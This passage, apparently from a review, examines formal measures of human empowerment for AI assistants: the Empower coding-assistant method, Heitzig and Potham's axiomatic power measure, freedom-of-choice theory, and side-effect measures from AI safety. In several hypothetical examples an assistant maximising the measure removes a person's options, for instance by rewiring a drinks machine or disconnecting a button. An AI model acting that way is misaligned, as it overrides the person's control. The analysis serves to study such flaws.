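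Even if the proof is sound, an assistant could oppose decisions that reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, and they don't want assistants to discourage such decisions. They also warn that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that disempowers its target, such as a political opponent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can also reduce bystanders' influence without being designed to harm anyone.

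### Language models that leave decisions to the person

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. The state is the program so far, and the assistant suggests a continuation. The person accepts or rejects it and then either writes the next token (a word or part of a word) or declares the program finished.

Their method, called Empower, does not measure the person's empowerment directly. It relies on an upper limit:

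$$I(L_h; L_+ \mid \ell) \le H(L_h \mid \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the program so far, $L_h$ the next token the person writes and $L_+$ the later text. If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low and writing it gives the person little influence. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when the person has a real choice to make.

To build the training data, the researchers take an existing program and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable the actual continuation is, one token at a time, without seeing the problem the program is meant to solve. The researchers keep the longest stretch whose total probability is above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold they choose, and train the assistant to produce that stretch and stop. The method needs no user ratings. Suppose the next seven tokens have the following probabilities.

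| Token | Its probability | Probability of the stretch so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.358 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.107 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.054 |

With $\eta = 0.32$, the setting in the main simulated tests, the stretch must have a probability above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens. With $\eta = 4$, the setting in the user study, the threshold is 0.0625 and the assistant learns to write six, including two to which the model assigned a probability below 0.5. The assistant in the user study therefore guessed much more readily than the one in the main simulations.

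A choice with high entropy may not matter. A programmer's choice between two variable names may be hard to predict and will affect the later text, but it doesn't change what the program does. Maximising empowerment itself has a similar problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it can favour broad influence over things that are irrelevant to a person's goals. Predictable actions can also be important. A nurse who always checks the dose before an injection is easy to predict, but an assistant that took over the check and got it wrong could cause serious harm. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents that carry out predictable actions automatically, where such mistakes could do more harm than a bad line of code.

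The simulated tests used 554 competitive programming problems, with the language model Gemma-3-27B acting as the programmer. The table gives the share of problems Gemma solved with each assistant. The alternatives include assistants without extra training and assistants trained on stretches of fixed or random length.

| Assistant model | Trained with Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
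| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

When the larger Llama-3.3-70B simulated the programmer, Empower again came first with all three assistants, but with Qwen3-8B it led by only 21.8% to 19.8%, a gap of about one standard error. The model that simulated the programmer had also written the "human" programs in the training data, so the assistants had been trained to predict that particular user. This cannot explain Empower's advantage over the other trained assistants, which learned from the same programs, but the results don't show how well the method would work with data from real programmers.

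Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each worked on a Python problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then with each of two assistants for up to 15 minutes, without knowing which assistant was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, but one was trained with Empower, while the other had no extra training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
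| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015, which corresponds to a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives 0.031. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The figures in the table imply that participants accepted about 17 of the Empower assistant's suggestions and rejected about 190, compared with about 21 accepted and 310 rejected for the other assistant. They may have preferred the Empower assistant largely because it interrupted them less.

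The untrained assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long, and it had not been trained on these kinds of programs. The study therefore can't show whether people preferred the Empower assistant because it left decisions to them or because its suggestions were shorter and it had been trained on similar programs. Its results are also about people's preferences and how they edited the code, not whether they solved more problems or had more influence over the finished program.

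## How can a person's power be defined by the goals they could attain?

Heitzig and Potham define a person's power by how likely the person would be to reach each goal in the goal set if they tried. They combine these probabilities into a single number, measured in bits. Human empowerment, by contrast, does not take the person's goals into account.

Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's power in two stages. They first score the person's ability to attain each goal (goal-attainment capability), then combine the scores for all goals into individual power. They justify each stage with axioms and prove which formulas those axioms allow.

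### The chance of reaching one goal

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For someone outside the sticking door, the goal of getting in contains every state in which they are inside. To calculate the person's capability for that goal, the assistant assumes they are pursuing it and uses the human behaviour model to predict what they would do. Because the pursuit is hypothetical, someone with enough money for either a holiday or a car can have a high capability for each, even though they cannot buy both.

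Write $C(s,g)$ for the person's capability for goal $g$ in state $s$. The axioms are as follows.

- **C1:** Capability depends only on how probable each trajectory is when the person pursues the goal and the assistant follows its policy. The behaviour of other people is averaged over all their possible goals.
- **C2:** Capability is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
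- **C3:** Capability is 1 if the person has already reached the goal and less than 1 otherwise, which introduces discounting.
- **C4:** If the person has not reached the goal and the interaction continues, capability depends only on the possible capabilities one step later and their probabilities.
- **C5:** It changes continuously with them and rises when they rise.
- **C6:** If two states are equally likely to lead to some next state, the capability in that next state does not affect which of the two scores higher.

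C6 is the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose a person is choosing between two roads that each have a 30% chance of leading to the same flooded bridge. Under C6, the person's prospects at the bridge cannot affect which road is better.

With these axioms, Heitzig and Potham can use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the central result of expected utility theory. If the person has not yet reached the goal and the interaction continues, capability must have the form

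$$C(s,g) = F\big(\mathbb{E}\left[f(C(s',g))\right]\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $f$ and $F$ are continuous, increasing functions with $F(f(0)) = 0$ and $F(f(1)) < 1$. The axioms say nothing more about $f$ and $F$. The table shows three pairs that satisfy them, with scores for three simple prospects. In the second prospect, failure makes the goal unreachable.

| $f(x)$ | $F(y)$ | Certain success in 1 step | 50% chance in 1 step | Certain success in 10 steps |
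|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $0.9y$ | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| $x^2$ | $0.9\sqrt{y}$ | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| $x$ | $9y/(9+y)$ | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The second pair treats risk more leniently than the first, and the third treats long delays more leniently. Heitzig and Potham choose the form in the first row because it is the simplest, with a discount factor $\gamma_h$ in place of 0.9. This gives the recursion

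$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if the interaction has ended outside } g,\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, with less weight on later success. The assistant computes it by working backwards from the end. Suppose the person has two chances to push the sticking door, which opens 80% of the time, and $\gamma_h = 0.9$. Before the second push, their capability for getting in is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Before the first, it is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.72) ≈ 0.850. If the assistant pulls the handle a quarter of the time, each push's chance of success rises to 0.85, and the person's capability before the first push rises to about 0.868.

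The recursion stops when the person reaches the goal, so someone who is immediately forced out again still counts as having succeeded. If staying there matters, the modeller has to define the goal by where the person is at the end.

### Combining the goals

Write $I(s)$ for individual power in state $s$. (Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, always has two variables in the brackets.) Seven axioms narrow down the formula.

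Under I1, neutrality, power depends on the capabilities but not on which goal each belongs to. Someone with a capability of 0.9 for finding food and 0.2 for hearing a favourite song is as powerful as someone with 0.2 for finding food and 0.9 for hearing the song. This excludes any formula that weights goals by their importance, so the measured power depends heavily on which goals the modeller lists.

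I2 requires power to change continuously and to rise whenever any capability rises. The highest capability alone would fail as a measure, because improving the person's second-best prospect would not change it. The number of goals with a capability above 0.5 would also fail, because it jumps when a capability crosses that threshold.

I3 is another independence axiom. If the person has the same capability for some goal in two situations, that shared value must not affect which situation ranks higher. This excludes a formula that adds up the capabilities and then adds the largest one again. Suppose the first situation has capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two goals, the second has 0.6 and 0.5, and both have the same capability for a third goal. If the third capability is 0, the first situation ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.7. If it is 1, the second ranks higher, with 3.1 against 3.0.

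A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that a formula satisfying I1 to I3 must be based on a sum with one term per goal. I4 says that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, which excludes the average and makes the terms the same however many goals there are. Together, the four axioms give

$$I(s) = \Phi\Big(\sum_g \phi(C(s,g))\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are continuous and increasing, and $\phi(0) = 0$.

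Under I5, reliability preference, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.9 and 0.1. I5 rules out measuring power by their sum, which stays at 1, or by the sum of their square roots, which falls from 1.41 to 1.26. The sum of their squares rises from 0.52 to 0.82, as I5 requires. In general, $\phi$ must be strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Welfare economists usually require the opposite for income, where a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one counts as an improvement.

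Under I6, delay invariance, multiplying every capability by the same factor must not change how situations rank. The strictly convex function $\phi(x) = x + x^3$ violates this. One goal with a capability of 1 scores 2, while two goals with capabilities of 0.6 score 1.632. If a delay halves all the capabilities, the scores become 0.625 and 0.654, so the order reverses. Only a power law, $\phi(x) = \alpha x^\zeta$ with $\alpha > 0$, avoids such reversals. I5 then requires the reliability preference $\zeta$ to be greater than 1.

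I7, composition additivity, concerns two situations that do not affect each other. If each goal in the combined situation consists of one goal from each part, the person's power must be the sum of their power in the parts. Someone who can choose freely between two outcomes in one part and among three in the other has six combinations. The sums inside the formula therefore multiply, and $\Phi$ has to be a logarithm to turn the product into a sum, as in Shannon's example of the relays. With bits as the unit, the result is

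$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^\zeta.$$

For one person, the logarithm doesn't change which of two known situations ranks higher, because any increasing function keeps the order. Heitzig and Potham called the choice of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" when they first proposed it in 2025, since combining several people's power would involve another transformation anyway. I5 and I6 matter more in practice because they determine how a gain for one goal trades off against a loss for another.

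### Scores for simple situations

If a person can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay, each term in the sum is 1 and their power is $\log_2 k$ bits, whatever the value of $\zeta$. When success is uncertain, their power depends on $\zeta$. The table gives individual power in bits, without discounting.

| Situation | Capabilities | $\zeta = 1$ | $\zeta = 2$ | $\zeta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
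| Choice between two certain outcomes | 1 for each of two goals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choice between two coin tosses | 0.5 for each of four goals | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Drinks machine | 0.9 for each of two goals | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Ten goals with even chances | 0.5 for each of ten goals | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0.32 |

For the drinks machine with $\zeta = 2$, the sum is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, and its base-2 logarithm is about 0.70. One can read 1.62 as an effective number of goals, which is lower than it would be for two certain options because the machine is unreliable.

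Heitzig and Potham exclude $\zeta = 1$, where two coin tosses count as much as two certain outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow it, and observe that a small $\zeta$ favours many moderate prospects while a large one favours a few very good ones. In the table, the ten uncertain goals score higher than the drinks machine at $\zeta = 2$ but lower at $\zeta = 3$.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give the formula a probabilistic reading. Suppose that someone draws one of the $N$ goals at random and that "success" at goal $g$ has probability $C(s,g)^\zeta$. Individual power is then

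$$I(s) = \log_2 N + \log_2 p(\text{success}).$$

With $\zeta = 2$, success could mean reaching the same goal in two independent attempts. The drinks machine delivers the right drink twice in a row with probability 0.81, so the formula gives 1 + log₂ 0.81 ≈ 0.70 bits, as before. The random draw only helps interpret the number, since the assistant still has no beliefs about which goal the person has.

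### How the 2026 version differs from the first

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called the measure "ICCEA power", short for informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous power. It already had the same outer formula, but they chose parts of it to give the assistant suitable incentives instead of deriving them from axioms. They justified the power law by requiring that the assistant's behaviour stay the same if a newly discovered risk multiplied every chance of success by the same factor.

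| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for a goal reached next step with probability $p$ | $p$ | $\gamma_h p$ |
| Capability for a goal the person has already reached | 0 | 1 |
| Condition on the goal set | Every trajectory fulfils at least one goal | Every state belongs to at least one goal |
| Can power be negative? | Yes | No |
| What the person expects of the assistant | The worst action it has not ruled out | Depends on the human behaviour model supplied |

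The extra discounting in the 2026 version lowers the drinks machine's score. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 2$, the score is 0.70 bits under the 2025 definition of capability and 0.39 bits under the 2026 definition, which makes each capability 0.81. The extra discounting can also change what the assistant does. In one of the paper's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the assistant decides how often to ask for confirmation. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the assistant asks twice under the 2025 definition and once under the 2026 definition.

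The new condition on the goal set, called coverage, ensures that at least one capability is always 1, so power cannot fall below zero. The drinks machine example violates this condition, because someone waiting to press a button has neither drink yet. Adding "still waiting" as a third goal would satisfy coverage and raise the undiscounted score to log₂ 2.62 ≈ 1.39 bits. Heitzig and Potham do not require coverage when they compare their measure with channel capacity in one-step examples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it altogether, so power becomes minus infinity if the person cannot reach any goal.

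Coverage also prevents I6, as written, from ever applying, so I6 cannot force the power law. I6 concerns a state in which every capability is smaller than in another state by the same factor, so every capability there must be below 1, and coverage guarantees that no such state exists. An easy repair is to apply I6 only to goals the person has not yet reached. If the person has already reached the same number of goals in both situations being compared, I3 lets us ignore those goals, and the rest of the argument works as before.

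The derivation of the logarithm has a similar problem, because it assumes that the capability for a combined goal equals the product of the capabilities for its two parts. Suppose a person can reach each part with certainty in one step, with $\gamma_h = 0.9$. Each part then has a capability of 0.9, and the product is 0.81. But the person reaches both parts in the same step, so the recursion also gives the combined goal a capability of 0.9. The final formula therefore adds up as I7 requires in one-step situations without discounting, but not with discounting. The 2025 version claimed only that power adds up across independent, simultaneous games when people are fully rational.

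### Goals that span two situations

Even without discounting, I7 depends on restricting which combined goals count. Suppose a person can turn each of two lamps on or off. If the possible goals are the four exact combinations, the person has 2 bits of power, 1 from each lamp. Adding the goals of having the lamps match and having them differ makes six goals and raises the person's power to about 2.58 bits. If every non-empty set of combinations counts as a goal, there are 15 goals and the person has about 3.91 bits.

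Many ordinary goals have this form. A couple looking for work may want jobs in the same city without minding which city. This goal is not part of either person's own job search, and it is not a pairing of one particular job for each. I7 requires power to add up only when the goal set leaves such goals out, but this does not imply that they are unimportant.

I7 also assumes that the person acts in each situation independently of the other. This is reasonable for two lamps, but less so for cooking dinner while on the phone.

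### When a fixed outcome beats a choice

Heitzig and Potham support I5 by comparing two certain outcomes with two coin tosses. Most people would agree that the certain outcomes give more power, but I5 also has less appealing consequences. With $\zeta = 2$, a small improvement to a goal with a capability of 0.9 adds nine times as much to the sum as the same improvement to a goal with a capability of 0.1. Suppose a person recovering from an injury has a capability of 0.9 for dressing unaided and 0.3 for walking to the shops. Treatment that changed these to 1.0 and 0.2 would raise the sum of squares from 0.90 to 1.04, even though the person most needs help with walking to the shops.

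An assistant may even gain by removing a choice. Suppose the drinks machine becomes less reliable and delivers the right drink only 60% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. If the assistant rewires the machine to serve tea whichever button the person presses, the capabilities become 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and the sum rises to 1. The person's measured power increases by about 0.47 bits, although their choice of button no longer affects which drink they get. Adding "still waiting" as a goal would increase both sums by 1 and leave their order unchanged.

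For two goals with equal reliability $p$, the fixed outcome wins whenever $2p^\zeta < 1$.

| $\zeta$ | Reliability below which a fixed drink scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 79% |

The problem shrinks as the number of options grows. With ten goals and $\zeta = 2$, the threshold is about 32%. The ranking is also partly defensible, because people find it hard to plan around a machine that often gives them the wrong thing. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose $\zeta > 1$ to encourage the assistant to reduce uncertainty. But here the assistant does so by taking control away, and a measure of power should reflect that loss.

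The meaning of I5 also depends on the formula chosen earlier for capability. Under the second pair of functions in the first table, a 50% chance counts as √0.5 ≈ 0.71 before discounting. With $\zeta = 1.5$, the four outcomes of the two coin tosses then sum to 2.38, compared with 2 for the two certain outcomes. This choice of functions and $\zeta$ satisfies I5 but reverses the example meant to support it. Requiring $\zeta > 1$ guarantees a preference for reliable outcomes only if capability is proportional to probability, which C1 to C6 do not require.

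### Why $\zeta$ might be 2

The axioms require only that $\zeta$ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham's main argument for choosing 2 compares three situations, each with $k$ possible outcomes and one goal for each outcome. If the person can bring about any outcome for certain, their power is $\log_2 k$. If the same outcome happens whatever they do, it is 0. If each outcome happens with probability $1/k$ whatever they do, every capability is $1/k$ and their power is

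$$\log_2\big(k \times (1/k)^\zeta\big) = (1-\zeta)\log_2 k.$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest seeing "nature" as a rival to the person, powerless when the person decides everything and all-powerful when the outcome is random. They argue that the person's power should be as far below zero in the random case as it is above zero when the person is in control. This requires $\zeta = 2$. For two drinks, the three values are then 1, 0 and −1 bits.

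The argument works only if power can fall below zero. That was possible in the 2025 version, where the argument first appeared, but coverage now rules it out. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the person's present situation counts as a fourth goal to satisfy coverage. Full control then gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits and a fixed outcome gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A random outcome gives more than 0 bits for every value of $\zeta$, so it can never be a full bit below the fixed outcome. The idea that nature gains whatever power the person lacks is also only a metaphor, and the axioms don't require the symmetry.

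Their other arguments are about mathematical convenience. With $\zeta = 2$, a related version of channel capacity takes a particularly simple form, and individual power is closely related to collision entropy. This is another measure of uncertainty, defined for outcome probabilities $p_i$ as $-\log_2 \sum_i p_i^2$. If a person cannot influence which outcome occurs, their capabilities are these probabilities, and their power is minus the collision entropy.

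Heitzig and Potham list $\zeta$ among the measure's normative parameters, so a designer could also set it by deciding how to rank particular cases. If the designer thinks that a choice of drinks with 60% reliability gives a person more power than a machine that always serves tea, $\zeta$ must be below about 1.36.

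## Which possible goals should count, and how much?

Individual power counts every goal in the goal set equally, so a modeller can change a person's measured power by describing their goals in more or less detail, even though the person can still do the same things.

Suppose a drinks machine never fails. With two possible goals, tea and coffee, the person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. The modeller could replace the tea goal with ten more specific ones. The table shows three ways of doing this, with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting.

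| Goals listed for tea | Capability for each | Sum, including coffee | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting tea | 1 | 2 | 1.00 bits |
| Ten amounts of milk, which the person can choose | 1 | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Ten deadlines, all met by one press | 1 | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Ten positions of the cup's handle, left to chance | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.14 bits |

The person could always choose how much milk to add, so the second row describes a freedom they already had in more detail. In the third row, the goals are to have tea within one minute, two minutes and so on up to ten, and the machine takes thirty seconds. The list has eleven goals, but the person still has only two buttons to choose between. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the person can reveal at most one bit about their goal. Extra detail can also lower the score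 when it concerns something the person doesn't control, as the last row shows.

These differences affect what an assistant does. Suppose the machine now fails to serve anything half the time, whichever button the person presses. With one goal per drink, the sum of squared capabilities is 0.50. If the assistant could raise the tea button's reliability to 55% by disconnecting the coffee button, the sum would fall to about 0.30, so the assistant would leave the machine alone. With the ten tea deadlines counted as separate goals, the same change would raise the sum from 2.75 to about 3.03, so the assistant would disconnect the coffee button.

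Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that distortions can arise because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. Economists and philosophers had encountered this problem earlier, when they tried to measure freedom of choice.

### Counting the options

An opportunity set contains all the options open to a person. As Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy explain, the options may be bundles of goods, political candidates or lawful activities, and researchers typically study axioms for the relation "offers at least as much freedom as" between such sets. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms in 1990:

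- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking of finite sets that satisfies all three axioms is the ranking by number of options. The proof first shows that sets of equal size offer equal freedom. For single options, this is the first axiom. Suppose it holds for all sets of $n$ options, and take two sets of $n+1$. If they share an option, remove it from both. The remaining sets have $n$ options each, so they offer equal freedom, and by independence they still do when the shared option is added back. If the two sets have nothing in common, swap one option in the first for one from the second. The new set shares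 an option with each of the original sets, so it offers the same freedom as both, and the original sets therefore offer equal freedom.

The remaining step is to show that a larger set offers more than a smaller one. By strict monotonicity, two options offer more than one. Adding the same further options to both sets, one at a time, preserves this ranking, so any set offers more than the same set with one option removed.

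Heitzig and Potham's first three axioms for individual power closely resemble these. Therefore, when success is certain and immediate, their measure ranks situations by the number of attainable goals, as Pattanaik and Xu's does.

The usual objection to counting options is that trivial ones count as much as important ones. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only by blue car. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If both now gain the use of a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free, although the first can choose between a train and a car while the second can choose only the colour of the car. Anyone who finds this wrong has to reject either independence or the first axiom. Amartya Sen also objected that counting ignores how good the options are, so that a choice among three jobs a person would hate counts as much as a choice among three they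 would love.

Potoms and Lauwers describe other ways to rank opportunity sets. One ranks each set only by its best option, so removing everything except a person's favourite doesn't change the set's rank. Another accounts for how much the options differ. That deals with the two cars, but someone has to decide how different a red car is from a blue one, or from a train.

### Allowing for tastes that may change

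Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asked why a person would want to keep options open. He considered people who regard a set of options as at least as good as any of its subsets, and who may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. He also required that an option which adds nothing to a small set adds nothing to any larger set that includes the small one. For example, if having a bus doesn't benefit someone with a bicycle, it doesn't benefit someone with a bicycle and a car.

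Kreps proved that such a person behaves as if they were "uncertain about future tastes". In the notation of Sadowski, the value of a set $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_s \mu(s) \max_{x \in A} u_s(x),$$

where each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, $\mu(s)$ is its weight, and $u_s(x)$ is how good option $x$ would be under that taste. For example, a person choosing how to travel home may feel energetic or tired.

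| | Energetic (weight 0.7) | Tired (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The bicycle alone is worth 0.76 and the bus alone 0.52. Together they are worth 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, because the person can wait to see how they feel before choosing. A second bus in a different colour adds nothing unless some taste distinguishes the two buses. Splitting a taste into parts doesn't change these values, as long as the parts' weights add up to the original weight.

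Both of the simpler rankings are special cases of this formula. If the person has only one possible taste, the value of a set depends only on its best option. If there is one taste for each option, each giving value to that option alone, and all tastes have equal weight, the formula counts the options. Foster's approach in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) also produces these two rankings as extremes, depending on the collection of preferences it starts from. Anyone who counts options equally is therefore also deciding which preferences matter.

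The same holds for individual power. In a one-step choice with $\zeta = 1$, no discounting and a person who makes no mistakes, the sum inside the logarithm is Kreps's formula with equal weights. Each goal corresponds to a taste, and the person's best action determines their capability for that goal.

However, choosing better weights from evidence is difficult. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) points out that existing versions of Kreps's formula cannot separate what a person might want from how likely they think they are to want it. In the travel example, suppose the person is energetic and tired equally often, but all the energetic values are 1.4 times as large and all the tired values 0.6 times as large. Every set of options keeps the same value, so an observer cannot tell the two cases apart from the person's choices between sets. Sadowski proposes observing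 how these choices change when the person receives outside information.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by giving every goal the same scale, from 0 to 1. They note that the fixed range also stops anyone with an unbounded utility from dominating the total. But the scale treats all goals as equally important by convention, since each counts as 1 once the person achieves it.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's model to a richer set of choices and obtained uniqueness results that were not possible in the original. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer commitment, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake. Individual power reflects the harm from a tempting option like the cake only if the human behaviour model predicts that the option will make the person less likely to reach another goal.

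### Capabilities that people have reason to value

Sen's capability approach gives more weight to some freedoms because people have reason to value them. He calls the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life, "functionings". A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings they could achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally hungry, but their capabilities differ because only the first could have eaten. Heitzig and Potham instead use "capability" for a number attached to a single goal.

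Sen leaves the selection and weighting of functionings to public reasoning. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead proposes a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. She argues that a just society must secure each of them for everyone up to a threshold. In her view, the capability approach needs a list because some freedoms are trivial and others harmful, such as an industry's freedom to pollute. Sen accepts lists made for particular purposes but objects to theorists fixing one list for all purposes before any public discussion.

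Adopting Nussbaum's or Sen's view would change a measure of power a great deal. On Nussbaum's view, no amount of play makes up for a lack of bodily health. Individual power is neutral between goals, so an extra radio station could make up for losing the ability to walk. A designer who followed Sen would need a procedure for the people affected to choose and revise the goals.

Heitzig and Potham do not restrict their measure to what people have reason to value. They note that an approach based on fundamental capabilities requires a deep understanding of what things mean, and that these capabilities are difficult to list. Their own measure relies mostly on structural facts, such as which states can follow which. A harmful goal may therefore count as much as any other. But they expect an assistant to avoid giving people the means to hurt others, because its objective also includes the potential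 victims' power.

### Measures from AI safety

Researchers in AI safety developed related measures to discourage side effects. An agent told to fetch a box might break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been in a baseline, such as one where the agent had done nothing:

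$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x} \max\big(R(s_{\text{base}}, x) - R(s, x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $R(s,x)$ measures how reliably and quickly the agent could get from $s$ to $x$, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

Every state has equal weight, so the penalty again depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose there is no discounting, the agent could otherwise reach every state, and half of the states contain an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes those states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If the modeller distinguishes nine flower arrangements in the intact vase but only one kind of broken vase, the penalty rises to 0.9.

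Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. It penalises an action $a$ by

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary reward $i$ after the action and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Gains cost as much as losses, because the purpose is to keep the agent from changing its abilities in either direction. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary rewards led to cautious and effective behaviour. This suggests that a goal set doesn't have to match what people want in order to discourage damage. Discouraging damage is an easier task than deciding which abilities to increase, though, since an assistant that increases them has to choose between tea and coffee.

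In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues averaged over a whole distribution of reward functions to define an agent's POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

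Suppose the agent can move to any of $k$ rooms and must then stay there, and each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent's POWER is the average value of the largest reward, $k/(k+1)$, which is about 0.67 for two rooms. Whether drawing a finer distinction between outcomes raises POWER depends on the reward distribution the modeller chooses. If the modeller divides one of the two rooms into ten parts with independent rewards, POWER rises to about 0.92. If the ten parts always have the same reward, it stays at 0.67, just as Kreps's value stays the same when the second bus is added.

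Heitzig and Potham describe their capability for a goal as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. They also point out that the two impact measures consider what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective. If a robot locks a door and keeps the key, it can still reach every room, so relative reachability may record no loss for it, even though a person on the other side has lost most of their options.

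### How to fill the goal set

Heitzig and Potham place only one formal condition on the goal set, coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. They call this a very weak form of goal-agnosticism, and it excludes very few goal sets. A single goal that contains every state satisfies it, and everyone then has a power of log₂ 1 = 0 bits in every situation. The ten deadlines for tea also satisfy it once the modeller adds goals for the remaining states.

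Most of the selection would therefore have to come from data. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goal set from how large language models represent world states and human goals. Training such models mostly requires statistics about what people in general want, so an assistant would not need data about a particular person's goals. Heitzig and Potham expect this to reduce the risk from wrong models of individuals. The approach doesn't by itself solve the splitting problem, because people write about some goals far more often and in more varied ways than others. Someone must still decide when two descriptions refer to the same goal, and goals that people seldom write about may be missing.

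An appendix to the same paper removes the separate list altogether. In a tree-shaped world, where only one path leads to each state, every state can be a goal of its own:

$$\mathcal{G} = \{\{x\} : x \in \mathcal{S}\}.$$

Assume that a person heading for a distant state always tries to take the next step towards it. Individual power then follows from the power in the next states:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma_h^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\, 2^{I(s')},$$

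where $p(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the person gets to $s'$ when they try to, given how the assistant and other people behave. The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already attained. For any state beyond $s'$, the person's capability is $\gamma_h$ times the chance of getting to $s'$ times their capability from there. Raising these products to the power $\zeta$ and adding them up gives the rest of the formula. The computer no longer has to add up a separate capability for every goal, which makes the calculation cheaper.

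For the drinks machine with 90% reliability, $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, a served drink ends the interaction, so each drink state has $2^{I} = 1$. The waiting state scores log₂ 2.62 ≈ 1.39 bits, as it did with "still waiting" as a third goal. Suppose the model also covers what happens after tea is served, when the person can add milk or leave it out. The tea state then has $2^{I} = 3$, and the waiting state has 1 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81 = 4.24, or 2.08 bits. With ten amounts of milk instead of two options, the waiting state reaches 3.42 bits. This measure doesn't need a list of goals, but the score now depends on the world model's level of detail, as it previously depended on the list.

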